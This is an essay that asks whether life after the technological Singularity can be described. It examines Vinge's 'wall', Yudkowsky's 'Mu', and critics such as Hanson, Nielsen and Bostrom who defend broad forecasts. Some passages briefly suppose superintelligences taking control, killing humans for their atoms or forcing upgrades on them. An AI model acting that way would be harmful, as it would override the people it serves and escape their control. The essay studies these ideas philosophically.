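# Does It Make Sense to Predict the "Day After the Singularity"?

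## What the phrase says and what it takes for granted

The technological Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, together with the rapid change that many people expect to follow it. The word has other meanings, but this one comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium. Vinge considered how the event might arrive, perhaps surprising even the researchers who set it off, and then asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". He wrote that he could offer only analogies, and named one, the rise of humankind among the animals. He added that we would be in the Post-Human era, and that he would sometimes feel more comfortable looking at such events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. Broderick (2012) summarized Vinge's answer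 as "Nobody knows."

Other people have been more willing to describe a world in which people wake up, have families and own things, with better technology around them. They might write, "On the morning after the Singularity, Anna will wake up, ring her mother and find that her savings have doubled." The general claim behind such sentences is that recognisable persons live recognisable days after the Singularity. We can call this the day-after picture. It could be a forecast, a guess at something nobody can know, a confusion, a habit that readers pick up from novels, or a wish. To decide between these, we need to know what a speaker must assume before the sentence about Anna can be true or false at all, and that depends partly on which Singularity the speaker means.

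### Three founding statements

The word first appeared in an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people's affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He did not mention thinking machines or a date, and he made no claim about what anyone can predict. He also did not make clear whether he or von Neumann chose the word. Just before describing this conversation, he quoted von Neumann on a different worry, that humanity's interests may change and its present curiosity about science may cease. That remark makes the singularity look like a change in what people do and care about at least as much as a change in their tools.

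In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise in intelligence that would leave human minds far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

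Vinge quoted both men and thought neither had gone far enough. He suspected that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In his view, Good had grasped the runaway growth of intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge also added to the possible causes. Superhuman intelligence might arise in computers, but also in large networks together with their users, in people joined closely to machines, or in biologically enhanced people. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also made a claim about knowledge that neither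 of the others had made, that past this point "our models must be discarded".

Each statement has different implications for Anna. If human affairs as we know them cannot continue, as in the conversation Ulam reported, then phone calls and savings accounts presumably stop too, or become something we would not call by those names. This counts against only the familiar form of her morning, since affairs of some unfamiliar kind might continue. Good's argument is compatible with everything in the sentence about Anna, and his proviso about control even assumes that human beings are still there afterwards to do the controlling. Vinge's version, taken literally, leaves us with no model from which to say anything about Anna.

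### Three ideas under one word

Later writers gave "singularity" more meanings. Sandberg (2009) counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and some of them conflict. In one, technical growth speeds up without any stated end. In another, the singularity is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth begins to slow. He noted that even Vinge's essay uses several meanings, and that people often conflate developments that are likely, but not certain, to occur together.

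Most of the nine fall into three groups, which Sandberg credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with identifying in 1998: verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability. Verticality is change so fast that a graph of progress would look almost vertical. Superintelligence is the existence of minds that far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after the Singularity, however hard they try, which is much stronger than admitting ignorance.

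Any of these could hold without the others. A burst of invention with no superhuman mind behind it would be verticality alone. Superintelligence without verticality would occur if a machine surpassed every living scientist but then had to wait forty years for laboratories, factories and permits. It is less clear what to say if superintelligence arrives, everything speeds up, and someone's forecast of the result turns out fairly accurate. We could say that there was no Singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom regarded this question as purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would not talk past each other.

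There is a good reason not to settle the question by definition. *Re: Black Goo*, a 1997 mailing-list post, replied to a correspondent who had defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. The post argued that this definition makes the Singularity relative to the observer. Someone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence would have no Singularity ahead of her, even while computing power exploded around her. The post suggested calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "Singularity" for the event. If the horizon differs from one observer to the next, there is no single day after it that everyone shares.

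Vinge himself later softened his claim that we cannot see past the Singularity. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a reply to a group of critics, reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He left the form of the post-human environment entirely open. He said that he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics as an analogy, and that nothing need become infinite. He said that what lies beyond is "less knowable". I think the word "less" is important, because a person can know less about the day after the Singularity than about next spring and still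 know something.

### Five presuppositions

A presupposition is something that must be true for a statement to be either true or false. Someone who says "the king is bald" presupposes that there is a king. The sentence about Anna has several presuppositions, which are easy to overlook because they are all true in ordinary talk about tomorrow.

"The morning after" assumes an event that can be dated and was over by the night before. Vinge distinguished two possible speeds for the transition. A hard takeoff takes very little time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and comes without obvious precursors. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may dispute exactly when it began and ended. Only a hard takeoff would have anything like a date. The limiting case uses "singularity" in a different sense, for the infinite information state that the physicist Frank Tipler theorized at the final collapse of the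 universe. Minds inside that universe would never reach the end in finite subjective time, so, as Sandberg observed, "there is literally no 'after'".

**A shared calendar.** The phrase assumes that Anna, her mother and the bank are all living through the same morning. Vinge framed his own question in months and days, which are human units. But in the same paper he imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, which would fit roughly 2,700 years of thought into one of their days. Their clocks would still agree, but what the keepers called "the day after" would be, for the mind, as long as most of a civilisation's history.

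The phrase assumes that the woman who wakes is the same person who went to bed. Many philosophers explain this by psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person at one time to a person at another. *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes two groups of people. Some, the "stay-behinds", remain unaltered, and if they survive, their continuity is no more puzzling than it is now. Others join or become the new minds, and Vinge asked what happens to them when pieces of an ego can be copied and merged. The idea of a day after could therefore make sense for Anna's mother, if she stays behind, but not for Anna, if she joins the new minds.

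**Concepts that still apply.** Savings depend on money, and money depends on scarcity. Ringing one's mother requires that there are mothers, and separate minds that have to call each other to talk. People built concepts such as work, ownership and family around particular facts, and these concepts can stop being useful when the facts change. A dentist in Utrecht can truthfully say that she owns no serfs, but this tells us nothing about how rich she is. A statement that Anna's savings have doubled might be just as uninformative, even in a world that still kept accounts.

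Predicting the day after the singularity takes for granted that the speaker has informative probabilities. A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability attached and a way to tell later whether it came true. The probabilities are informative if they rate some outcomes as more likely than others; a forecaster who gives every outcome the same chance tells her listeners nothing about which to expect. This requirement concerns the person speaking today, not the world she speaks about. Anna may ring her mother that morning even though nobody had any reason to expect it, so a speaker without informative probabilities could say that she will and be right by luck, but could not offer the statement as a forecast.

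### False, unknowable, incoherent

The picture can go wrong in three ways, and everyday sentences go wrong in the same ways. "The bakery opens at eight" is false if the bakery opens at nine. "My great-great-grandmother sneezed on her tenth birthday" is either true or false, but no one will ever find out which: it is unknowable. "Her husband is late again", said of a woman who has never married, is incoherent in the sense that matters here. There is no husband to be late or on time, and waiting by the door will not settle the matter. (Bertrand Russell would have called a sentence of this sort simply false. P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false, and talk of presuppositions follows Strawson.)

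If the Singularity comes on a definite day and kills everyone, an outcome Vinge listed as possible, the sentence about Anna is false. If she does wake and ring her mother, but no evidence available now favoured that outcome over many others, the sentence is true, but no one could have known it when it was said. And if the transition takes thirty years with no agreed end, or if the person who wakes is a merger of Anna and eleven other people, the sentence lacks something it needs to be true or false.

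These failures call for different replies. Evidence can correct a false forecast, and a speaker can sometimes repair an incoherent one by rewording it, for instance by replacing "the day after" with "in the decade when machines overtook people". Neither evidence nor rewording helps when nobody can know the answer in advance. The failures also exclude one another more than people in this debate usually recognize. A critic who says that a sentence makes no sense cannot also say that we can't know whether it is true, because on her account it is neither true nor false. She can call some parts of the picture incoherent and others unknowable, but then she has to say which parts are which.

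### Where the views part

People who think nobody can describe life after the singularity dispute the speaker's probabilities because human and superhuman minds differ. For the same reason, they usually also doubt that persons will last and that familiar concepts will still apply. Their opponents think broad forecasts remain possible, so they defend informative probabilities about large features of the world, but not about details such as Anna's morning. They can accept that concepts such as money and family may no longer apply, as long as something else about the future stays predictable.

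The view that ordinary life would go on requires assuming much more. Its holders argue that persons would persist and that our concepts would still apply. Some of them argue this by denying that there would be a sharp break, so they have to give up the phrase "the day after", though they can keep most of what people mean by it.

Critics who trace the picture to fiction ask where the speaker's confidence came from. Novelists need characters whom readers can follow. According to the SF Encyclopedia, writers who regard post-Singularity minds as incomprehensible avoid portraying them directly, for example by showing the effect of raised intelligence on animals. If the picture contains familiar people because novelists needed such characters, their familiarity is not evidence about the future. This argument weakens the basis for the speaker's probabilities but doesn't show that the picture is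 false.

Someone who treats the picture as a goal makes no claim about how probable it is. They can want to phone their mother on the morning after the Singularity even if they think it unlikely. But the wish still requires that there could be such a morning, and that the person who experiences it would be them. The disputes over the dated break, the shared calendar and lasting persons therefore apply to people who want this future as well as those who predict it.

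## The view that life afterwards cannot be described

The sentence about Anna leaves out the new mind. A forecaster might know a great deal about Anna and her mother but have no idea what a mind far more intelligent than theirs would do overnight, and so be unable to guess what Anna will wake up to. Vinge argued that because of this gap between minds, our models of the future will fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young programmer who hoped the Singularity would come soon, argued in 1998 that even asking what life will be like afterwards is a mistake.

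### The gap between minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge reported that the science-fiction writers who worked hardest at extrapolating technology "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their extrapolations led to it soon. By itself, this shows only that skilled people found a task hard. An argument that life afterwards cannot be described must also explain why they found it hard.

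Vinge argues from how fast different creatures solve problems. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Extrapolation normally assumes that the same sort of minds will keep producing inventions. Where that assumption fails, a forecaster would have to think of what a better mind would think of, and she could do that only if she were already as capable as that mind. Vinge left this last step implicit, but the claim that life afterwards cannot be described depends on it.

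People can sometimes predict how a technology will be used without knowing how to design it. Someone in 1800 who could not have designed a telephone might still have guessed, from what she knew of people, that they would pay to talk to a sister in another town. So Vinge needs a further reason to think that our knowledge of people will also stop helping us predict life after the singularity.

His reason is that the new minds might differ from ours in kind. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster weakly superhuman, and a mind that is better in kind strongly superhuman. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind. That criticism applies to many pictures of the day after. We can fairly easily imagine Anna's new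 assistant reading contracts a million times faster than her solicitor, because we are imagining a quick solicitor. The dog example suggests that extra speed alone would never produce some kinds of understanding, and that humans may lack some of them.

Vinge still made several guesses about the post-Singularity world, and he thought the best ones would come from considering strong superhumanity. The new minds would communicate at rates far above speech or writing. They might tell themselves apart from others by how much information flowed between them. There would still be work for minds of roughly human ability inside larger systems, though some of those minds would be so single-minded that we would put them in a mental hospital. Knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. If all our models must be discarded, Vinge had no basis for any of these guesses, because he reached them by reasoning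 about networks and minds with the concepts he had in 1993.

### Goldfish, butterflies and fleas

Critics examined the comparison with animals five years later. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. By then the comparison was usually with goldfish, and Hanson took Vinge to believe that posthumans are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

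Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything, including other goldfish, not because they rank too far below us on a single scale. Humans can think abstractly, and we have whole sciences of how minds might work. On this view, Vinge's analogy holds only if there is another step above us as large as the step from no abstract thought to some. There might be, but the existence of one such step is weak evidence for a second, and the dog and goldfish examples provide no further evidence.

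Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, also considered whether animals are helpless. Hal Finney pointed out that an insect has no understanding in our sense, so he considered its model of the world instead. A butterfly's instincts lead it to flowers and away from large animals, which helps it avoid people who try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have done even better at living alongside us. Finney concluded that we might be like ants to the new minds and still predict some of their behaviour, at the level of detail that our own models capture.

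This is a good correction to the claim that a lesser mind can know nothing about a greater one, but it helps the forecaster less than Finney suggested. Fleas became suited to human hosts without predicting them, because natural selection removed the fleas that did badly once those hosts existed. A simple creature can therefore come to cope with a complicated one after many generations of living with it, but anyone describing Anna's morning in advance has no such history to draw on. The butterfly is right only that people are large and sometimes dangerous. A human equivalent might be "stay out of their way", which is useful advice but doesn't describe telephones or savings.

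### Yudkowsky's "Mu"

Yudkowsky was one of Hanson's thirteen commentators. He listed six questions that people argue about, and to "What will life be like after the Singularity?" he answered "Mu". The word comes from Zen, and people use it to reject a question whose presuppositions fail. Vinge had claimed that we lack the means to find the answer. Yudkowsky claimed that there is no answer to find, because the question brings in assumptions that would no longer hold. He later disowned much of his thinking from the 1990s, but this remains the most radical form of the view, and he gave reasons for it:

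1. When people think about an unknown future, they carry over the assumptions they normally make and then imagine a change to them.
2. They got those assumptions by observing what is normal, and what is normal is the product of a vast network of causes.
3. The chains of causes end in evolution, in the physics of everyday objects, and in the game theory of mortals (roughly, how beings who can die and who want different things compete and cooperate).
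4. None of these survives superintelligence.
5. So anyone who wants to argue about life afterwards must build the argument from nothing, well enough to program it into an AI that starts with no assumptions at all.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, identified two barriers to describing life after the singularity. The more familiar is the complexity barrier, the worry that some thoughts may be too intricate for human brains. The other, the simplicity barrier, would remain even if we could follow every thought. He wrote that most of what is complicated in human life is an accident of history, and that a superintelligence starting again would have no reason to reproduce it.

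The first step seems right, at least as a description of how people usually think. The sentence about Anna takes a present-day morning and changes her bank balance. We should therefore check the assumptions we carried over, though some of them may turn out to be true.

The next two steps may rest on an incomplete list of causes. Yudkowsky referred specifically to the laws of everyday physics because he expected superintelligence to reorganize matter at a much smaller scale. The underlying laws would still apply, as would arithmetic and logic, so any assumption that depends only on these would still be supported. Such assumptions are not enough to predict that Anna will come to the telephone, but Hanson and others thought they left room for more general forecasts.

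### Whether effects outlast their causes

Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which treats different sorts of cause alike. A candle keeps burning after you throw away the match that lit it, but it goes out if you take away the oxygen that sustains it. The argument works for causes that sustain their effects. If a cause only started something, we need a further reason to expect the effect to disappear when the cause does.

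Evolution is mostly like the match, in that what it started can continue without it. Natural selection is the reason Anna's ancestors came to love their mothers, but Anna loves hers because of how her brain works, and her brain would still be there the morning after natural selection stopped. She might ring her mother for reasons that began on an African plain and no longer serve any purpose. Similarly, people in Lisbon speak a language descended from Latin more than fifteen centuries after Rome lost control of the city.

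Money is different, because it lasts only as long as goods are scarce and people want different things. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies much better to Anna's savings than to her phone call. But he did not show that these conditions would end; he only asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one agent.

Yudkowsky's most striking example was a basketball in flight. He observed that it uses an enormous number of particles, each of which could be computing something, to work out one simple curve. A superintelligence could replace the ball with a simulated one and have almost all of that computing power left over, and he thought that matter would never go back to its old, wasteful use. But a mind has a reason to save the matter in basketballs only if it doesn't have enough. Resources would then still be limited, and several minds with different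 aims would still have something to bargain or fight over. His claims that basketballs will vanish and that game theory will no longer apply can both be true only if one mind is in charge, or if all the minds want the same thing.

Yudkowsky answered the candle example by arguing that people alter things instead of rebuilding them because they have limited time, resources and patience. Programmers, who control their material better than most people do, throw out far more, and he had sometimes deleted an entire program after a new insight. A superintelligence would never get bored, since it could pass dull work to subprocesses, so it would have no reason to patch an old world when it could design a new one. If he is right, Anna's love for her mother would not survive through inertia alone, because a superintelligence would be deciding what to keep.

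This saves the argument by adding a premise about what superintelligences want. A being that can rebuild everything may still leave some of it alone, and will if it values what is there or has no interest in it. The premise also looks like one of the defaults that Yudkowsky warned about, since he arrived at it by observing programmers. In the same essay, he wrote that he had no idea what superintelligences would want. He reduced the matter to whether they would need our atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would force an upgrade on us. We would die if they needed the atoms and did not value us. If they valued us and would not force us to change, we would live on in some simulated world until we chose to grow up.

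The essay also lists sixteen ways in which human and superhuman minds might exist in the same world, with a rough rating of how likely each is. Yudkowsky gave moderate probability to "leakage", in which the new minds quickly leave our universe for somewhere better and humanity keeps an untouched world, perhaps with a few interesting leftovers. He gave low probability to an archive, in which people's earlier selves go on running as programs while later versions grow into something else. He rejected several others as implausible. These ratings seem to assume that the question of what life will be like has an answer.

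He could reply that "Mu" applies only inside the Singularity. When he described the simplicity barrier, he noted that he was speaking of how things look from inside, so his sixteen exceptions didn't matter. That makes his position consistent but much narrower. The question is then ill-posed only for those who join the new minds, and anyone left behind can still sensibly ask it. He even said he might bet that the new minds' behaviour, as humans would observe it, would obey a few simple rules that anyone could understand.

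Calling the question ill-posed raises a further difficulty. In his comment for Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that human civilization, our bodies and our physics would not survive. If he was right, "What will life be like?" is a bad question because it assumes there will be something we would call life. But in that case the day-after picture is false, and Yudkowsky believed he knew enough about the period to say so. His "Mu" therefore depends on a confident forecast, and we can ask for evidence for it as we would for any other forecast.

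### Sullivan's reply

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, attacked the complexity barrier. He proposed that all undamaged human beings, and any other sentient minds, can comprehend the same things, though they differ in how quickly they do so and how much they can hold in mind at once. He based this on a result from the theory of computation, that a very simple computer called a universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can do what such a machine does. Sullivan concluded in *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list post from July 1998, that he can emulate the computer if it can emulate him.

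This is a reason to think the comparison with dogs is misleading. Sullivan allowed that a computer differs in kind from a wristwatch, and he thought that dogs cannot abstract as humans can. But an old computer and a new one differ only in speed and memory, and he saw no reason to believe in a further jump above us. He also thought it slightly incoherent to use the theory of computation to argue that machines could think, and then to suppose that such a machine would do something beyond computation. He admitted that he might never find out if he was wrong.

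Yudkowsky called the claim "flat wrong". He described a process that no machine with fewer than a quintillion states could produce. A person could work through it on paper, one state at a time, but a brain with about a hundred trillion synapses could never represent its behaviour as a whole. He doubted that real superintelligences would depend on anything so large, but added that even a short program might be too dense for a human to see what it was doing. Someone could train a dog to move the tokens of a Turing machine without the dog understanding the computation.

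The dog with the tokens is the better argument because it creates a problem for Sullivan on his own terms. If carrying out a computation were enough for understanding it, the trained dog would understand whatever it computed, and the difference between dogs and people would disappear. Understanding must therefore require more than following the steps, and the theorem about Turing machines does not guarantee that humans will always meet that requirement. Sullivan may still be right that they will, since people have been good at inventing new concepts when the old ones failed. *Incomprehensible Minds*, another post from that summer, described the opposing view as the idea that the important concepts are ones that minds like ours cannot grasp, but nobody has shown that such concepts exist.

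Even if Sullivan is right that we could understand such a mind, it doesn't follow that we could predict what it will do. A student can check every line of a proof she could never have found, and a year earlier she could not have said what it would prove. A forecast also has to be ready in time. If the new mind thinks a million times faster than we do, as Vinge imagined, a person would need millennia to work through one day of its reasoning. Sullivan acknowledged this problem, comparing the human to an old computer trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day, and he accepted that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came. Emulating a program with pencil and paper also requires having the program, and on the day before the Singularity nobody has a copy of the minds that will come out of it.

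Sullivan's second point, which these objections don't refute, is that being unable to predict something differs from being unable to imagine it. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of cryonics. Sullivan took Vinge's wall to mean that we cannot imagine any possibilities at all, which he thought plainly untrue. We can imagine many, and if we keep trying, one of our guesses may come close to what actually happens, though we won't know in advance which. This is enough to rebut "Mu", because a guess can only come close if there is something for it to be close to. But it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe the sentence about Anna.

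### What Vinge gave up

In his comment, Hanson asked Vinge to disavow the wall. He thought the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people, and that some of Vinge's admirers used it to rebuke anyone who tried to think past the wall. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds in some general way. He fell back on the milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable" and described a superhuman that would be fairly easy to imagine. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human being, but beneath that part would be a vast and capable organization, which it would experience as extraordinarily good intuition.

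Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson found it hard to object to the milder phrase, and turned to timing instead. He said most thoughtful people would accept that we can hardly picture what our descendants will be like after a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge's radical claim was that a comparable change might take only a few years. If the future is hard to describe because of how much development separates it from us, the day after the singularity could be fairly easy to describe even if the thousandth year after it is impossible to describe, unless nearly all of the development happens overnight.

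Nine days later, after Vinge restated his position to the list, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that big changes will come when we get superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept. This is slightly unfair, because Vinge was still claiming that the coming changes would be hard to explain in a way that earlier ones had not been. Railways were a big change, but someone could have explained them to an observer in 1820 in an afternoon. However, Vinge gave no measure of how hard the coming changes would be to explain, so it would be difficult to say afterwards whether he had been right.

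He gave up the claim that we must discard every model. If the new world is only less understandable than the old one, we can still learn something about it from some of our models, and nobody can dismiss a description just because it is about life after the Singularity. He also gave up any reason not to attempt such descriptions. He wrote that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death, which could not be true if speculation were worthless.

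Vinge still held that the difference would be one of kind, and his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. On 19 September, as Finney and colleagues record, he wrote that the change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. Some on the list preferred the word "horizon" to "singularity", but he rejected it because a horizon recedes as you walk towards it and you remain the same person. He compared the coming change to an embryo growing into a child. You could call the child an enhanced embryo, he said, but the change is so large that it seems odd to describe it as the embryo moving on to better things.

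## The view that broad forecasts remain possible

Vinge granted that some of our models might still hold after the Singularity, which let his critics ask which ones. They pointed to limits that physics and mathematics place on any mind, the pressures of competition, the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence, and the tendency of a capable mind to get what it aims at. They thought they could say something about the world after the Singularity, but none claimed to predict details such as whether a particular person would ring her mother.

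In his comment for Hanson, Bostrom gave a practical reason for attempting forecasts. He pointed out that anyone who fully accepted the unpredictability claim would have no reason to steer the Singularity towards a good result, because she could not tell what her efforts would lead to. A philanthropist, for example, would have no basis for choosing a careful laboratory over a reckless one.

### A fog instead of a wall

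Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind would make the future somewhat harder to see. He thought that our view fades into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has, rather than ending at a sharp horizon. In *Re: The Singularity*, a post of 22 July 1998, he argued that forecasting gets harder the further ahead we look, whatever year we start from. Someone who believes in Vinge's wall has to make the stronger claim that there is a special date, and that forecasting past it from an earlier time is harder than the number of years ahead would explain. Hanson asked for a reason to believe this.

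Hanson's correspondent had said that the range of possible developments suddenly explodes, and that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that a great deal lies between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. This seems right, since people can predict that a colleague will come to work on Monday without thinking of her as a machine.

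Hanson also argued that knowledge does not come labelled with the years it applies to. In his view, banking experts already know things that bear on banking after the Singularity, and people in 1998 knew more about 2098 than people in 1898 did. Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, disagreed. His *Re: The Singularity*, from two days earlier, suggested that a single superintelligence might have no use for banks, and that its art might be as far from ours as ours is from a chimpanzee's.

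Hanson's argument shows that our ability to forecast need not drop off suddenly, but it doesn't show how far ahead we can forecast. He measured distance into the future in years. If most of the change came within a few months, a gradual decline in our ability to forecast could still look much like a sudden one.

### What counts as predictable

Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist and another of Hanson's commentators, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". Most predictions are about things that are not certain, and he proposed that an event is predictable if we consider some outcomes more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Nielsen doubted that AI would come to dominate everything people care about controlling. Even if it did, he thought it ridiculous to say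 that we could make no useful predictions about the result, though they might be much less reliable than before.

We can test his definition with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives four outcomes the probabilities in the second column.

| Outcome | The forecaster | Equal odds on four outcomes | Equal odds on thirteen outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mind controls nearly everything | 0.4 | 1/4 | 1/13 |
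| Several rival minds share control | 0.3 | 1/4 | 10/13 |
| Human beings stay in charge | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/13 |
| Nobody is left | 0.1 | 1/4 | 1/13 |

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. To find the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, we multiply each probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and add up the results. The forecaster's uncertainty is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.85 bits. Someone who claims to have no idea would give each outcome a chance of 1/4 and have 2 bits of uncertainty. The future is therefore predictable in Nielsen's sense, although the forecaster is only slightly less uncertain than that person.

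Suppose someone divides the second outcome by the number of rivals, with one category for each number from two to ten and a last one for eleven or more. These ten categories replace one outcome, so the list now has thirteen. The person with no idea gives each of them 1/13, which raises her probability of several rivals from 25% to 77%, though she has learned nothing about rivals. If the forecaster spreads her 0.3 evenly over the ten new outcomes, her uncertainty is 2.84 bits, against 3.70 for equal odds. She now seems to know a fair amount, where on the short list she seemed to know almost nothing, even though her probabilities for the original four outcomes haven't changed.

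Whether the future counts as unpredictable therefore depends on how someone divides it up. This partly helps Nielsen, because a sceptic who expresses her ignorance as equal odds on one list is making a prediction on the other, though she can also decline to give any probabilities. But it also makes his standard too easy to meet, because unequal odds may reflect only how someone wrote the list. A better test is whether the forecaster has evidence for her odds, and whether they prove more accurate than someone else's on a list that both people accepted in advance.

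### Limits on any mind

Nielsen suggested starting with what cannot happen. Some people expected that anything physics allows would become possible after the Singularity, and concluded that prediction was pointless. He replied that even if that expectation was right, we still know rather little about what physics allows, and we can find out more. For example, Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, has the less obvious consequence that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which gives us good reason to think that nobody can do either.

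In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that quantum mechanics rules out a device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s, so someone in 1930 could in principle have predicted that no superintelligence would ever have such a device, without knowing anything about how a superintelligence thinks.

Mathematics also sets limits. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a compressed description of it. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently in every case. The time and memory required grow so fast that even cases of modest size cannot be solved in practice. Nielsen said that the same had been proved for quantum computers, but that remains a conjecture.

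Vinge conceded the general point. He recalled once suggesting, possibly through a character in a story, that people after the Singularity might be able to attain any goal they could state, provided they could objectively measure success. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain.

The research group AI Impacts has since used a similar example from chaos theory. When a pinball bounces between round disks, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with every collision. After twelve collisions it has grown about 244 million times, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one as large as the disks. Even a superintelligence could not predict the ball's path beyond that point. But it may still be able to move the disks, so a limit on what it can foresee does not always limit what it can bring about.

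These forecasts assume that we have the laws of nature right. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, collected earlier arguments on both sides. We know the rules of chemistry very precisely, and we know why they hold, so we can be confident that no agent will use ordinary chemistry to turn lead into gold. On the other hand, people in the tenth century could not have set bounds on what people in the twentieth would do, and we have no special reason to think that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This objection applies to some limits more than others. New physics could overturn the ban on faster-than-light signals but not a mathematical proof, though it might allow a new sort of computer that the proof doesn't cover.

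Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, because people are bad at forecasting these even in their own society.

### Competition and the empty sky

Bostrom thought economics might help. If several independent agents compete, he argued, economic rationality should let us predict some of what they do. We can expect a trader to stop paying ten for something it can get for five, even if we don't know how it thinks, because otherwise it will lose ground to traders that do. Hanson offered the mailing list one of his own papers as an example of a mathematical prediction, derived from first principles, about behaviour after the Singularity.

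Clemmensen thought Hanson's paper was well reasoned but objected that it started from unsupported assumptions, chiefly that superintelligences will want to expand and that there will be more than one of them. He imagined a superintelligence that checks Hanson's reasoning and finds that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. It might then look into its own mind and infer that all superintelligences will want to merge.

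The assumption that there will be several minds matters more than the assumption about what they want. If only a few of many minds want to expand, those few may still end up with most of the territory, much as natural selection favours the plants that spread. A single mind has no rivals to lose ground to, so it can be as unambitious or as wasteful as it likes. Bostrom himself suspected that there might not be several competing agents.

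He was more confident about expansion, predicting that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, proposed a new kind of philosophy "whose aim is prediction" and discussed how such an expansion might work. A civilisation a few hundred years ahead of ours could probably build machines that copy themselves from materials they find, and send them outwards at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light.

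Bostrom made this forecast while discussing why we see no aliens, and their absence already gives us a little evidence about it. If life starts easily, often develops into civilisations like ours, and those civilisations usually expand, then one of the expanding spheres should have reached the Earth by now, and we would have noticed. Since none has, either very few civilisations get as far as building the machines, or those that do tend not to spread in the way Bostrom predicted, but we can't tell which from the absence of aliens alone.

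### The values of the builders

If one mind ends up in control, what happens next will depend largely on what it wants, and Bostrom thought we might be able to predict that too. In *Re: After the Singularity*, a July 1997 post, he suggested that the future of a growing region around the Earth might depend on the higher-order desires (roughly, desires about what to desire) of influential people in the society that develops the first superintelligence. He developed this idea into what he called the track hypothesis in his comment for Hanson the following year.

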